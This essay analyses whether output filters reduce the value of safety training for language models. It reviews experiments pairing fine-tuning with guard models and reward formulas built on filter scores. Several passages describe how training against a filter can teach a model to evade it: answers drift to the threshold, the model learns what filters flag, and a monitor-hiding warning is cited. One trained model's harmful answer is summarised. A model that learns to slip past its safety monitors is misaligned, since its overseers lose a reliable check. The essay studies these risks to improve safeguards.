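A developer may hold the model itself to a fixed safety standard regardless of its filters. If the invented developer requires a harmful-answer rate of no more than 1% in a test with filters off, t stays at 4.6 and the filter reduces the rate of harmful answers reaching users to 0.05%. Premise 1 still holds, since the last three units of training prevent little harm when the filter is on, but the developer keeps that training anyway.

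Such a standard looks wasteful if the filter works as expected, because the three units of training then prevent harm that the developer values at only 0.95. If the filter actually misses 20%, they prevent harm valued at 3.8. The standard is worthwhile when the true miss rate is above about 16%, so it protects against the harm that results if the developer overrates the filter. It also makes sense for a firm that supplies a model to others and cannot know how good their filters will be.

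A standard for the whole system can even make filters and training complements. Suppose the firm will release a model only if no more than 0.05% of harmful requests succeed. Training alone would have to reach t = 7.6, but with the filter 4.6 is enough. Without the filter, a firm that could manage five units of training but not 7.6 would have no reason to train the model, because it couldn't release it. With the filter, the firm trains the model thoroughly and releases it. The filter therefore makes the model itself safer, but it also exposes the public to a model that would otherwise not have been released.

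Filters can also make training cheaper by supplying data for it. A filter in daily use collects examples of what people are trying, including attacks that the safety team hasn't thought of. Researchers also use guard models to prepare training sets. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a method for preserving a model's safety training while someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. It uses a guard model called WildGuard in preparing the safety data, and it turns unsafe responses into training examples by telling the model that the request was harmful and asking it to refuse. Preparing the data for one model takes about 13 minutes on a single high-end chip. (Training a model directly against its own filter is a different matter, because the model may only learn to get past the filter.)

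Training would have to become much cheaper to cancel the displacement. If the filter's data halved the cost of a unit of training, the invented developer would choose t = 2.3 behind a filter with a 5% miss rate. The bare model would then give harmful answers 10% of the time, compared with 20% at the full training cost and 1% if there were no filter. To keep the rate at 1%, the cost would have to fall twentyfold, the same factor by which the filter reduces the benefit of training.

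### Experiments with both

A direct test of premise 1 needs four versions of the same model: one with neither safeguard, one with only the filter, one with only the training, and one with both. Researchers can then check whether the training achieves less when the filter is present. Zbib and colleagues ran this comparison on their five Arabic-capable models. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, and used Llama Guard 3 as the filter. The test set had 1,254 harmful prompts and 10,823 harmless ones. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

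| Model | Original | Original + guard | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned + guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 86.2 / 19.4 | 86.7 / 19.4 | 92.3 / 16.5 | 89.2 / 16.9 |
| Fanar | 74.7 / 28.8 | 82.2 / 5.4 | 90.0 / 14.0 | 93.7 / 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 81.7 / 14.0 | 92.8 / 22.0 | 89.9 / 18.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 72.8 / 10.1 | 92.8 / 22.6 | 82.4 / 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 71.5 / 8.8 | 92.4 / 18.6 | 86.9 / 11.6 |

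Fine-tuning raised the refusal of harmful prompts by 6 to 23 percentage points without the guard and by 3 to 15 points with it, and every model gained less with the guard. The guard blocked too little to explain this difference, so the result supports premise 1 less well than it seems to. On four of the original models, the guard added about two points or less to refusal. If it had continued to block the same share of what the model let through, fine-tuning would have kept about 90% or more of its gain on those four, but it kept only 42% to 68%.

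This is because, after fine-tuning, adding the guard made four of the five models refuse fewer harmful prompts. A filter that only blocks cannot do this, since it can only turn answers into refusals. Adding the guard also cut the original Fanar's refusals of harmless prompts from 28.8% to 5.4%. The guard's verdicts must have replaced some refusals with answers, but Zbib and colleagues do not explain how they combined the verdicts with the models' responses. They note that Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Arabic.

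In most of the models in this experiment, the guard undid part of the training, so the gains neither added up nor simply overlapped. This shows that adding another layer doesn't always help, but it provides little evidence about how a working filter changes the value of training. The smaller differences are also uncertain, because an automatic judge decided what counted as a refusal, and it agreed with human labels on 88.7% of the responses that people checked. Failing to refuse also didn't always mean giving harmful help. Of the 44 responses in the human check that failed to refuse a harmful prompt, 25 gave harmful help, while the others included confused replies and safe redirections.

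Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) offer a cleaner comparison in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, although the measure they apply to the model isn't really safety training. They fine-tuned five models to carry out tasks by writing and running code. All the training examples were harmless, but the models then refused harmful tasks less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate, for instance, fell from 20% to 3%.

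To restore the refusals, Hahm and colleagues developed PING, which starts the agent's reply with a sentence such as a statement that it will help with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. Another language model proposes many such sentences, and PING keeps the one that best combines refusing harmful tasks with completing harmless ones. PING doesn't change the model's weights, but it makes the model itself refuse, so it can stand in for training here. Hahm and colleagues then added guard models, and the system refuses a task if either PING or the guard leads to a refusal.

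The next table gives the percentage of harmful coding tasks refused, with WildGuard as the filter. The last column is calculated from the reported results, assuming that WildGuard catches the same share of the tasks that get past the agent with or without PING.

| Agent | Neither | WildGuard | PING | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 41.9 |
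| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.1 | 32.6 | 29.9 | 38.9 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.5 | 31.8 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.0 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | 26.9 | 69.5 | 80.8 | 77.0 |

In all five agents, PING raised refusals by less when WildGuard was present, as premise 1 predicts. The loss was largest for Qwen, where PING raised refusals by 27 points without the guard and by only 6 with it. PING kept about half of its gain in GLM, about 60% in GPT-4o mini, and about 80% in Llama and Gemini. With Llama Guard 3, which caught much less than WildGuard in most of the agents, PING kept between 80% and 97% of its gain. This is consistent with the simple formula, which implies that a weaker filter displaces less of the gain.

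In four of the agents, the two safeguards overlapped more than they would if they were independent. The overlap was greatest in GLM, where WildGuard caught 31% of the harmful tasks that the agent didn't refuse without PING, but under 1% of those it didn't refuse with PING. The safeguards reinforced each other slightly in Gemini, where WildGuard's catch rate rose from 25% without PING to 37% with it. Hahm and colleagues couldn't edit Gemini's replies because the model is closed, so they put PING's sentence at the end of the user's prompt instead. This difference in method doesn't explain Gemini's result, because they also did this for GPT-4o mini, where the safeguards overlapped.

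The combination did not seem to make the agents less useful. Hahm and colleagues didn't report refusals of harmless coding tasks, but they counted how many of 124 harmless tasks each agent completed. PING changed the completion rate by between −5 and +2 percentage points, and adding WildGuard to PING did not change it. This was an easy test, however, because these tasks were simulated household chores, like putting an apple in the fridge, which a guard is unlikely to flag as an attack on a computer system.

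The heavy overlap fits the example of easy and hard requests. Most of these agents refused almost nothing at first, so many of the tasks that PING taught them to refuse were probably easy ones that WildGuard already caught. Training of this kind loses more of its value than the filter's overall miss rate would suggest. The PING results probably exaggerate this loss for a developer deciding whether to continue training a model that already refuses nearly all easy requests.

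## Whether people relax when another safeguard is present

Premise 2 of the compensation hypothesis is that developers notice when a filter makes safety training less valuable, and do less of it. Outsiders have no data on how AI companies' safety budgets change when they add a filter, so the evidence comes from other people who can rely on a safeguard: drivers, nuclear guards, factory inspectors and volunteers in a laboratory game. The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that is lost because people take less care. If better brakes should prevent 100 deaths but prevent only 70 because people drive faster, the offset is 30%. Premise 2 needs only an offset above zero, but a filter would leave users no safer than before only if the offset reached 100%.

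### Safer cars and faster drivers

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The economist Sam Peltzman then estimated the rules' effect on road deaths. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

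*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises Peltzman's explanation before attacking it. According to Peltzman, a driver who expects to survive a crash can drive more aggressively and use the time saved to earn money, which makes crashes more common. The new safety features protect people inside the car but do little for pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, so in his account extra deaths outside cars cancel out the lives saved inside them.

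This amounts to an offset of 100%, which is hard to establish from trends in published death figures because it requires an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. Any error in that estimate produces an error in the offset. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) is more cautious about drivers' behaviour and calls the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking, which could mean an offset of 10% or of 90%.

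Robertson thought that neither Peltzman's assumptions nor his data supported his conclusion. His later, more direct study, *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), used detailed data on 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for vehicle type and age. He found that the federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, and estimated the total reduction at about 37,000 deaths.

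He also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions between the regulated cars and pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, where Peltzman's theory predicts more. This is strong evidence against a full offset, but it doesn't rule out a partial one, because some of the required features also protect people outside the car. A dual braking system helps a driver stop before hitting a pedestrian, so drivers could have become a little more careless and still hit fewer people.

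The argument went on for a long time. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) notes that many researchers still believed the standards had failed to save lives, and *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) describes a literature testing the effects of speed limits, safety devices and alcohol policies. The especially strong evidence from motor racing mentioned earlier comes from studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, by Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010). An AI company competing to release the best model is arguably more like a racing driver than a commuter.

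Driving faster in a safer car is risk compensation rather than crowding out, so evidence from people who share a safety task with another safeguard would be more relevant to the compensation hypothesis.

### Why more guards might mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Don Norman summarizes Sagan's reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Safeguards that look separate can fail together, people who share a check do it less thoroughly (shirking), and people who feel safer take more chances (overcompensation).

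The shared failure to worry about among guards is an insider who secretly works for the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 20 about an 18% chance. But Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that one insider among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, while one among 20 should make little difference.

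Norman's example of overcompensation resembles the case of a developer with a filter. If engineers add a second limit detector to a machine, its operators become willing to run past the first limit because they expect the backup to catch any problem. His example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice the error, but we can't confirm that from one crash.

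Bunn shows how sensitive Sagan's conclusion is to the strength of shirking. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each is 0% effective. Bunn tried one version in which each added guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, and another in which the factor is 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that guards succeed or fail independently, an assumption that reproduces Bunn's results.

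| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the multiplying versions more plausible because many facilities around the world use large numbers of guards, and the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are worth nothing. He also notes that no public data existed on how strong shirking is.

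The row with two guards is the most relevant to AI models. Even on Sagan's assumptions, the second guard raises security from 75% to 84%. Two guards do worse than one only if sharing the job cuts each guard's effectiveness from 75% to below 50%. A filter has an advantage over a second guard because sharing the job doesn't make it less effective. Only the developer can relax, and it has to relax a great deal before users end up worse off. If the filter misses 5% of harmful answers, the bare model would have to give them more than 20 times as often as before. In the previous section's invented example, the rate rose exactly 20-fold, which left users no better or worse off.

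Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation. Managers in the simulation hire guards whenever security seems to fall short of the level they want. When they hire faster than they can vet and supervise, infiltration becomes more likely, so security rises at first and then falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring still more guards, making matters worse until the budget runs out. Shirking wastes some of the extra guards and aggravates the damage from infiltration. Overcompensation alone does not cause a backfire, but it makes the system more vulnerable to one. These results follow from Sagan's assumptions and are not evidence that real guards behave that way. Ghaffarzadegan chose simulation partly because real data on security are hard to get.

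Bunn also describes how adding guards can weaken a security force even if no one relaxes. A plant told to increase security quickly may check new recruits less carefully, make its existing guards work longer hours, or hold down pay to protect its profits. He reports some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that all three happened at some American nuclear power plants after the regulator ordered tighter security. This seems closer to crowding out than shirking is. An AI company that pays for its filter team out of the safety training budget would weaken the model in the same way, even if the training team worked as hard as before.

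An extra safeguard can also make people try harder. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn argues that they would be much more likely to fight if there were enough of them to win. Similarly, a safety team might give up on making a model refuse every dangerous request if it expected attackers to get through anyway. It might take the work more seriously if a filter made success look possible. This is speculative, but no more so than the idea that a filter would make the team relax.

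Bunn proposed measuring the effect in mock attacks, which American nuclear facilities already held using equipment similar to laser tag. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because a guard force is unlikely to take seriously the idea that its own members shirk. He also recognised that they might hide the problem, since guards who know they are being tested have a reason to pay attention.

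### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Laboratory experiments on shared inspection are a closer match to filters, because they test whether people do a safety check less well when a reliable machine does it too. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long.

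One group worked alone. The other group received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found. The inspection was simulated, and the researchers chose the marks. Every defect was marked in the first 240 pictures, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 pictures were not.

The students working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.30. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.067, so the result is only suggestive, especially with so few people.

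The students who worked with the robot probably still did better overall. Those working alone found about 80% of all defects, or roughly 19 of the 24 in the last set. The robot's 19 marks plus the 3.3 defects its partners found come to 22.3, assuming the students left the correct marks in place. If the partners had searched as well as the lone students, the total would have been 23.2. By this rough calculation, relaxing offset a little under a quarter of the benefit of having the robot.

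The way the students worked showed no sign that they had relaxed. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture, sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11, and reported trying hard and feeling responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this to a study in which pilots looked at the display showing their aircraft's flight mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong.

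Cymek and colleagues didn't measure attention, and practice could also explain the result. By the last 80 pictures, the students working alone had searched for 72 defects without help, whereas every defect the other group had seen was marked in red. That group may simply have been worse at spotting unmarked defects. This would matter for developers, since a safety team that leaves the hard cases to a filter may lose the skill to handle them.

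Other experiments give mixed results. In a study by Cymek and Manzey, summarised in a later paper by Cymek and colleagues, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone did. In a study by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people who filled gift bags with cotton balls alongside a robot were no slower or less accurate than when they worked alone, although they tended to report making less effort.

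In both quality-control experiments, the person who relaxed checked second and could see how good the first check was, whereas a developer trains the model first and the filter comes afterwards. This difference may not matter much if the developer already knows how well the filter performs in tests, but none of these experiments tested whether people take less care when they expect someone to check their work later. The students also knew that researchers were studying them, and had nothing to lose if they missed a faulty board. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* quotes Cymek as calling the laboratory setting the main limitation and asking for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces.

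### An experiment on an AI race

Developers also have to watch their competitors, who may get ahead of a company that is being careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play rival companies developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payment. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

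A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players in these groups chose Unsafe 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% of the time respectively. The researchers had predicted in advance that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but they found no difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

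Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player could expect to earn slightly more by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe, even at a maximum risk of 90%. By the paper's calculations, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each at that risk, and about 27 at a maximum risk of 60%. A player who always chose Safe against such a rival would lose the race and could expect only 5.4. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 each.

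Players did seem to respond to each other. In one exploratory model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round as after the opponent had played Safe. In the analysis planned in advance, the corresponding link narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices when both players had just played Safe, but the link was significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The authors caution that none of these associations shows that one player's move caused the other's.

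The game tests how people behave in a competition. It contains no filter or other second safeguard, so it doesn't test how they behave when one is present. It doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, since every participant had a rival. The closest thing to a safeguard is the lower maximum risk, which makes unsafe behaviour less dangerous. The share of unsafe choices was about eight percentage points higher in the group with a 10% maximum than in the group with a 60% maximum. If the winners had played like the average player, their chance of a setback would still have fallen from about 33% to about 6% under the lower maximum, and the extra unsafe choices would have offset only about 3% of the benefit. Even this small response is uncertain, because the researchers added the 10% group later and recruited it separately. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23%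 in the 60% group.

### What carries over to AI developers

A driver who crashes may die, whereas most of the harm from a misused chatbot falls on people other than its developer. The invented example in the previous section suggests that bearing less of the harm doesn't make a developer cut training more when a filter is added, but does make the same cut more dangerous. If that developer bore only half as much of the harm, the filter would still cut its training by three units, but the developer would start with a less safe model. Its bare model would give harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests before the filter was added and 40% afterwards, instead of 1% and 20%.

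Drivers also adapt mostly by habit, such as by braking a little later, while a company has to decide to move money or staff. This could make the company's response larger, because a manager who sees that the filter catches nearly everything can quickly reassign a whole team. It could also make the response easier to prevent, because the company can require someone to approve any cut in safety training.

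Habit still matters inside the company, since individual engineers write the training examples and decide when they are good enough. Cymek and colleagues cite a review by Karau and Williams, which found that people working in a team reduce their effort more when no one can assess their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner performs well, and when their work duplicates their partner's. A good filter also performs well and duplicates much of what safety training does. The company can assess the training team's contribution only if it tests the model with the filters off.

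Nobody seems to have run an experiment or survey on whether machine-learning engineers take less care when they expect a filter to check the model's output. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by paying engineers to write examples for safety training, telling half of them that a strong filter will check the finished model's output, and training a model on each group's examples. They should then compare the models with the filter off, not just the hours each group worked, because the students who inspected circuit boards after the robot had checked them missed more defects but spent no less time looking.

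## Training a model with its filter in the loop

A model can lose some of its refusals when developers train it to do well as part of a system that includes a filter. The model's own responses then count in training only as far as they change what users receive. This may happen even if the safety team works as hard and spends as much as before, so the team's budget would not show the loss.

In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) study this kind of training in detail using reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a formula gives each answer a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with higher rewards more likely. What the model learns depends heavily on how the formula treats a harmful answer that the filter would have caught.

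### Answers at the edge of the filter

Suppose a filter scores answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and blocks those above 0.5. The obvious formula rewards the model whenever the filter doesn't block its answer. If a user asks how to pick a lock and the model's first attempt scores 0.7, training will favour versions that score below 0.5. A version that scores 0.45 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.05, and it probably keeps more of what the user asked for, so the formula gives the model no incentive to lower the score further.

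Ball and Haupt argue that answers therefore collect near the threshold. The plain-language summary of *Don't Walk the Line* explains that this is where filters make the most mistakes. A small scoring error there is enough to block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through.

The argument depends on the formula being pass or fail. If the developer rewarded lower scores more, an answer scoring 0.05 would earn more reward than one scoring 0.45. The argument probably also requires the formula to reward usefulness, because otherwise refusing is the safest way past the filter. Ball and Haupt did not train a model merely to avoid being blocked, so they have no direct evidence of the drift.

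The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of a pass-or-fail reward by the developers of the open Qwen models. They rewarded a small model only when their own filter, Qwen3Guard, rated both its reasoning and its answer as safe. The model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, so it mostly refused instead of writing borderline answers. But all the training prompts were harmful, so the model lost nothing by refusing every time. The drift that Ball and Haupt describe seems more likely if training also includes harmless prompts and a reward for being useful.

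### Rewarding distance from the threshold

Ball and Haupt's alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers for being far from the threshold on either side:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here R is the reward and u is a helpfulness score from a separate model. The second term is 0 for an answer at the threshold and approaches 0.5 at either extreme. A clearly safe answer that scores 0.02 gets 0.48 from this term. A clearly dangerous answer that scores 0.98 also gets 0.48, because the filter can easily block it.

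They justify this with a theorem about how much the whole system's behaviour is worth to its designer. It has three assumptions:

1. As an answer's score rises, blocking it never becomes less valuable.
2. As an answer's score rises, letting it through never becomes more valuable.
3. At the threshold, blocking an answer and letting it through are equally valuable.

It follows that the system does worst on answers exactly at the threshold, and never does worse as scores move further from it. Below the threshold, the filter lets answers through, and by the second assumption, letting an answer through is worth at least as much there as at the threshold. Above the threshold, the same reasoning applies to blocking.

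Ball and Haupt also give conditions that guarantee the first assumption. An answer with a higher score must be at least as likely to be harmful as one with a lower score, and blocking a harmful answer must be at least as good as blocking a harmless one. Among harmful answers, and separately among harmless ones, the value of blocking must not fall as the score rises.

These assumptions are mild, but they do not justify giving the two extremes the same bonus. Suppose t is the true probability that an answer is harmful, and that delivering a harmless answer is worth 1, delivering a harmful one −1, and blocking any answer 0. The system's value then falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 0.5 and stays at 0 up to t = 1. All three assumptions hold, yet a clearly dangerous answer is worth no more than a borderline one and much less than a clearly safe one.

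We could make the extremes equal by setting the value of blocking a harmful answer at 1 and of blocking a harmless one at −1. The system's value is then 2|t − 0.5|, which has the same shape as Ball and Haupt's bonus. This is a strange way to value a system, because catching a nerve agent recipe that the model need not have written earns as much credit as answering a student's chemistry question. In Boundary Guidance, only the helpfulness score u can make the safe side more attractive.

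The theorem also assumes that the relationship between score and harm is fixed, but training might change it by teaching the model to write harmful answers that score low. Ball and Haupt cite a warning by Baker and colleagues that too much optimisation against a monitor can lead a model to hide what it is doing. Ball and Haupt also accept that current filters may not be accurate enough when the stakes are very high, even for answers that score far from the threshold.

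### Results with the filter on

Ball and Haupt trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Gemma 2 model, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and used Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The 7,880 training prompts were 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. They ran each model through the prompts once and limited its answers to 96 tokens, about a short paragraph.

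GPT-4.1 then rated the whole system's output on new prompts for harmfulness (0 to 3) and helpfulness (1 to 4). Each cell in the table gives the average harmfulness, then the average helpfulness. "Helpfulness only" means training on u alone, and "distance only" means training on |t − 0.5| alone. The next part of this section describes the variant in the last column.

| Model | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Helpfulness only | Distance only | Prompt-aware |
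|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.17 / 2.26 | 0.15 / 2.38 | 0.01 / 1.40 | 0.27 / 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.04 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.76 | 0.03 / 2.75 | 0.29 / 2.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.04 / 2.66 | 0.11 / 2.65 | 0.01 / 2.67 | 0.16 / 2.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 / 2.77 | 0.03 / 2.71 | 0.05 / 2.79 | 0.05 / 2.80 | 0.27 / 2.52 |

Boundary Guidance made all four systems less harmful, although the reduction in harm for the 14B model narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Helpfulness rose significantly in two models and did not change significantly in the other two.

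However, the distance bonus was often unnecessary. In all three Qwen models, training on helpfulness alone reduced harmfulness by about as much. Only Gemma clearly benefited from adding the bonus, which cut its harmfulness from 0.11 to 0.04. The models also produced little borderline output even before training, when 80% to 93% of their answers to jailbreak prompts scored below 0.1 or above 0.9. Training raised this share to between 97% and 100%.

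The results are also somewhat fragile. Ball and Haupt trained each model only once per formula, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. When they trained the 7B model on distance alone with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, harmfulness fell only from 0.19 to 0.16. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, harmfulness still fell in all four distance-only models, but helpfulness dropped in the three smaller ones.

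These scores all measure the model and its filter together, not the model alone. Ball and Haupt automatically gave every blocked answer the best harmfulness score and the worst helpfulness score, and they told the judge to give flat refusals the worst helpfulness score too. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb therefore scores about the same as one that writes the instructions and has them blocked. The smallest model's distance-only result, with almost no harm and very little help, could mean either that the model refuses most requests or that the filter blocks most of its answers.

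The figures on borderline answers have the same problem, because they combine scores below 0.1 with scores above 0.9. Boundary Guidance may have made the bare models safer, since u may favour safe answers, or it may have made some of them less safe. Ball and Haupt have released their code, and each model fits on a single high-end chip, so other researchers could repeat the training and test the models with the filter off.

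### Rewarding answers that are easy to block

In a further experiment, Ball and Haupt made the reward depend on the prompt as well as the answer. If the filter rated the prompt safe, safer answers received a higher reward. If it rated the prompt unsafe, more clearly unsafe answers received a higher reward, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. The reward for an unsafe prompt was −(1 − t), where t is the answer's score and a higher score means a more unsafe answer. A refusal scoring 0.02 would receive −0.98, nearly the lowest possible reward, while a full set of bomb instructions scoring 0.97 would receive −0.03.

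The result was worse for users. Average harmfulness rose in three of the four models and did not change in the smallest. In the 14B model, harmfulness nearly doubled on average, from 0.14 to 0.27, and on directly harmful questions it rose by 0.30 from a starting point of 0.33. Helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 points in every model.

Ball and Haupt conclude that the formula trained the models to stop refusing, and that the filter missed some of the explicit answers they gave instead. They drew the first conclusion from reading the models' answers and did not report a count of refusals. In one answer that got past the filter, the 14B model apologised for having to provide the information, then listed illegal online communities and explained how to join them anonymously.

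The bare models almost certainly became much less safe. The paper's closest measure of this is the number of blocked answers, which the model wrote and the filter rated unsafe. That number rose from 33 to 305 for the 14B model, from 55 to 289 for Gemma, from 88 to 360 for the 7B model and from 178 to 417 for the smallest model. The filter may have been wrong about some of these answers, but the three larger systems were about as helpful as before on harmless prompts, or slightly more so, which suggests that most of the extra blocks were on harmful requests.

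The plan partly worked. For the 14B model, blocked answers increased ninefold while the harmfulness of the system's output only doubled, so the filter seems to have caught a larger share of the harmful answers. But the model wrote so many more harmful answers that users were still worse off.

If a better filter had caught nearly all the explicit answers, harmfulness would have fallen, and tests of the complete system might not have shown how weak the model's refusals had become. A single training pass through fewer than 8,000 prompts was enough to weaken them.

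The experiment shows that a training objective that relies on a filter can weaken the model behind it, but not that AI companies use such an objective. Ball and Haupt rejected the prompt-aware formula because it failed. They say that training a model to reduce its chance of being filtered is standard, but the three papers they cite present general methods of learning from preferences between answers and don't describe companies training models against their own filters.

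A milder version could arise by accident. Suppose a team tries ten training recipes and keeps the one that scores best with the filter on. Refusing requests that the filter would have blocked anyway doesn't improve the score, so a recipe that weakens those refusals and makes the model slightly more useful will score higher. Unlike in the displacement calculation, nobody decides to do less training. It is unknown whether any company selects its models this way.

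### Using the filter as a judge

A filter can also make the bare model safer during training if the reward penalises every answer that the filter rates unsafe. The Qwen developers' second formula does this, so the model is not rewarded for writing something that is easy to block. An unsafe answer scores at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, while a separate model scores any other answer for helpfulness.

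They tested the trained model on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Since Qwen3Guard had supplied the rewards, they used a much larger Qwen model and WildGuard as judges instead. The test ran without a filter, so the judges rated the model's own answers. The table gives the results with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Reward used in further training | Safe according to large Qwen model | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusal rate |
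|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Filter's verdict only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Verdict, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With the second formula, the bare model became much safer while refusing less often. The developers did not separate refusals of harmful prompts from refusals of harmless ones. But if the refusal rate covers the whole test set, which was about 90% harmful, most of the safe answers were not refusals. The model must have given harmless responses to harmful prompts. A filters-off test that counted only refusals would wrongly suggest that this model had become less safe.

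The improvement came with a lower score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. With reasoning switched on, the model's score fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, although its score in a comparison of general answer quality rose.

The two judges give different estimates of how much safer the model became. The share of answers rated unsafe fell from 35.3% to 1.9% with WildGuard, a factor of about 19, and from 52.5% to 13.5% with the larger model, a factor of about four. WildGuard is a filter like Qwen3Guard, so the model may have learned what filters flag instead of what is harmful, which would explain part of the difference. However, WildGuard already rated fewer answers unsafe before training, so the gap does not prove this.

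If the model did learn this, the filter would add less protection after release. Training with Qwen3Guard as the judge removes the harmful answers that Qwen3Guard detects and leaves those it misses. If the developer then placed the same filter in front of the model, it would have little left to block, and the two safeguards would fail on the same requests. A developer who wants both safeguards to contribute should therefore train with one filter and deploy a different one, preferably built from different data.

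### Training the two together

Other researchers have also combined models and filters in training, but they differ in which of the two they improve. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) improves the model. It fine-tunes five models and uses WildGuard to judge whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the model refused. Half of the 26,000 training prompts are harmless, to stop the model from learning to refuse everything, as the Qwen model did when its developers rewarded it for the filter's verdict alone. The paper also tries Qwen3Guard as the judge, to check that the results do not depend on one filter.

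*CHILLGuard* (2026) improves a filter for Chinese text. A language model rewrites training examples to make them harder to classify, and the filter trains on the results. The method then sorts examples into four levels of difficulty, based on whether the filter classified them correctly and how good the rewriting was, and uses them to train the final filter. The rewriting model is used only to produce difficult examples, and the method strengthens the filter without changing the chatbot's own safety.

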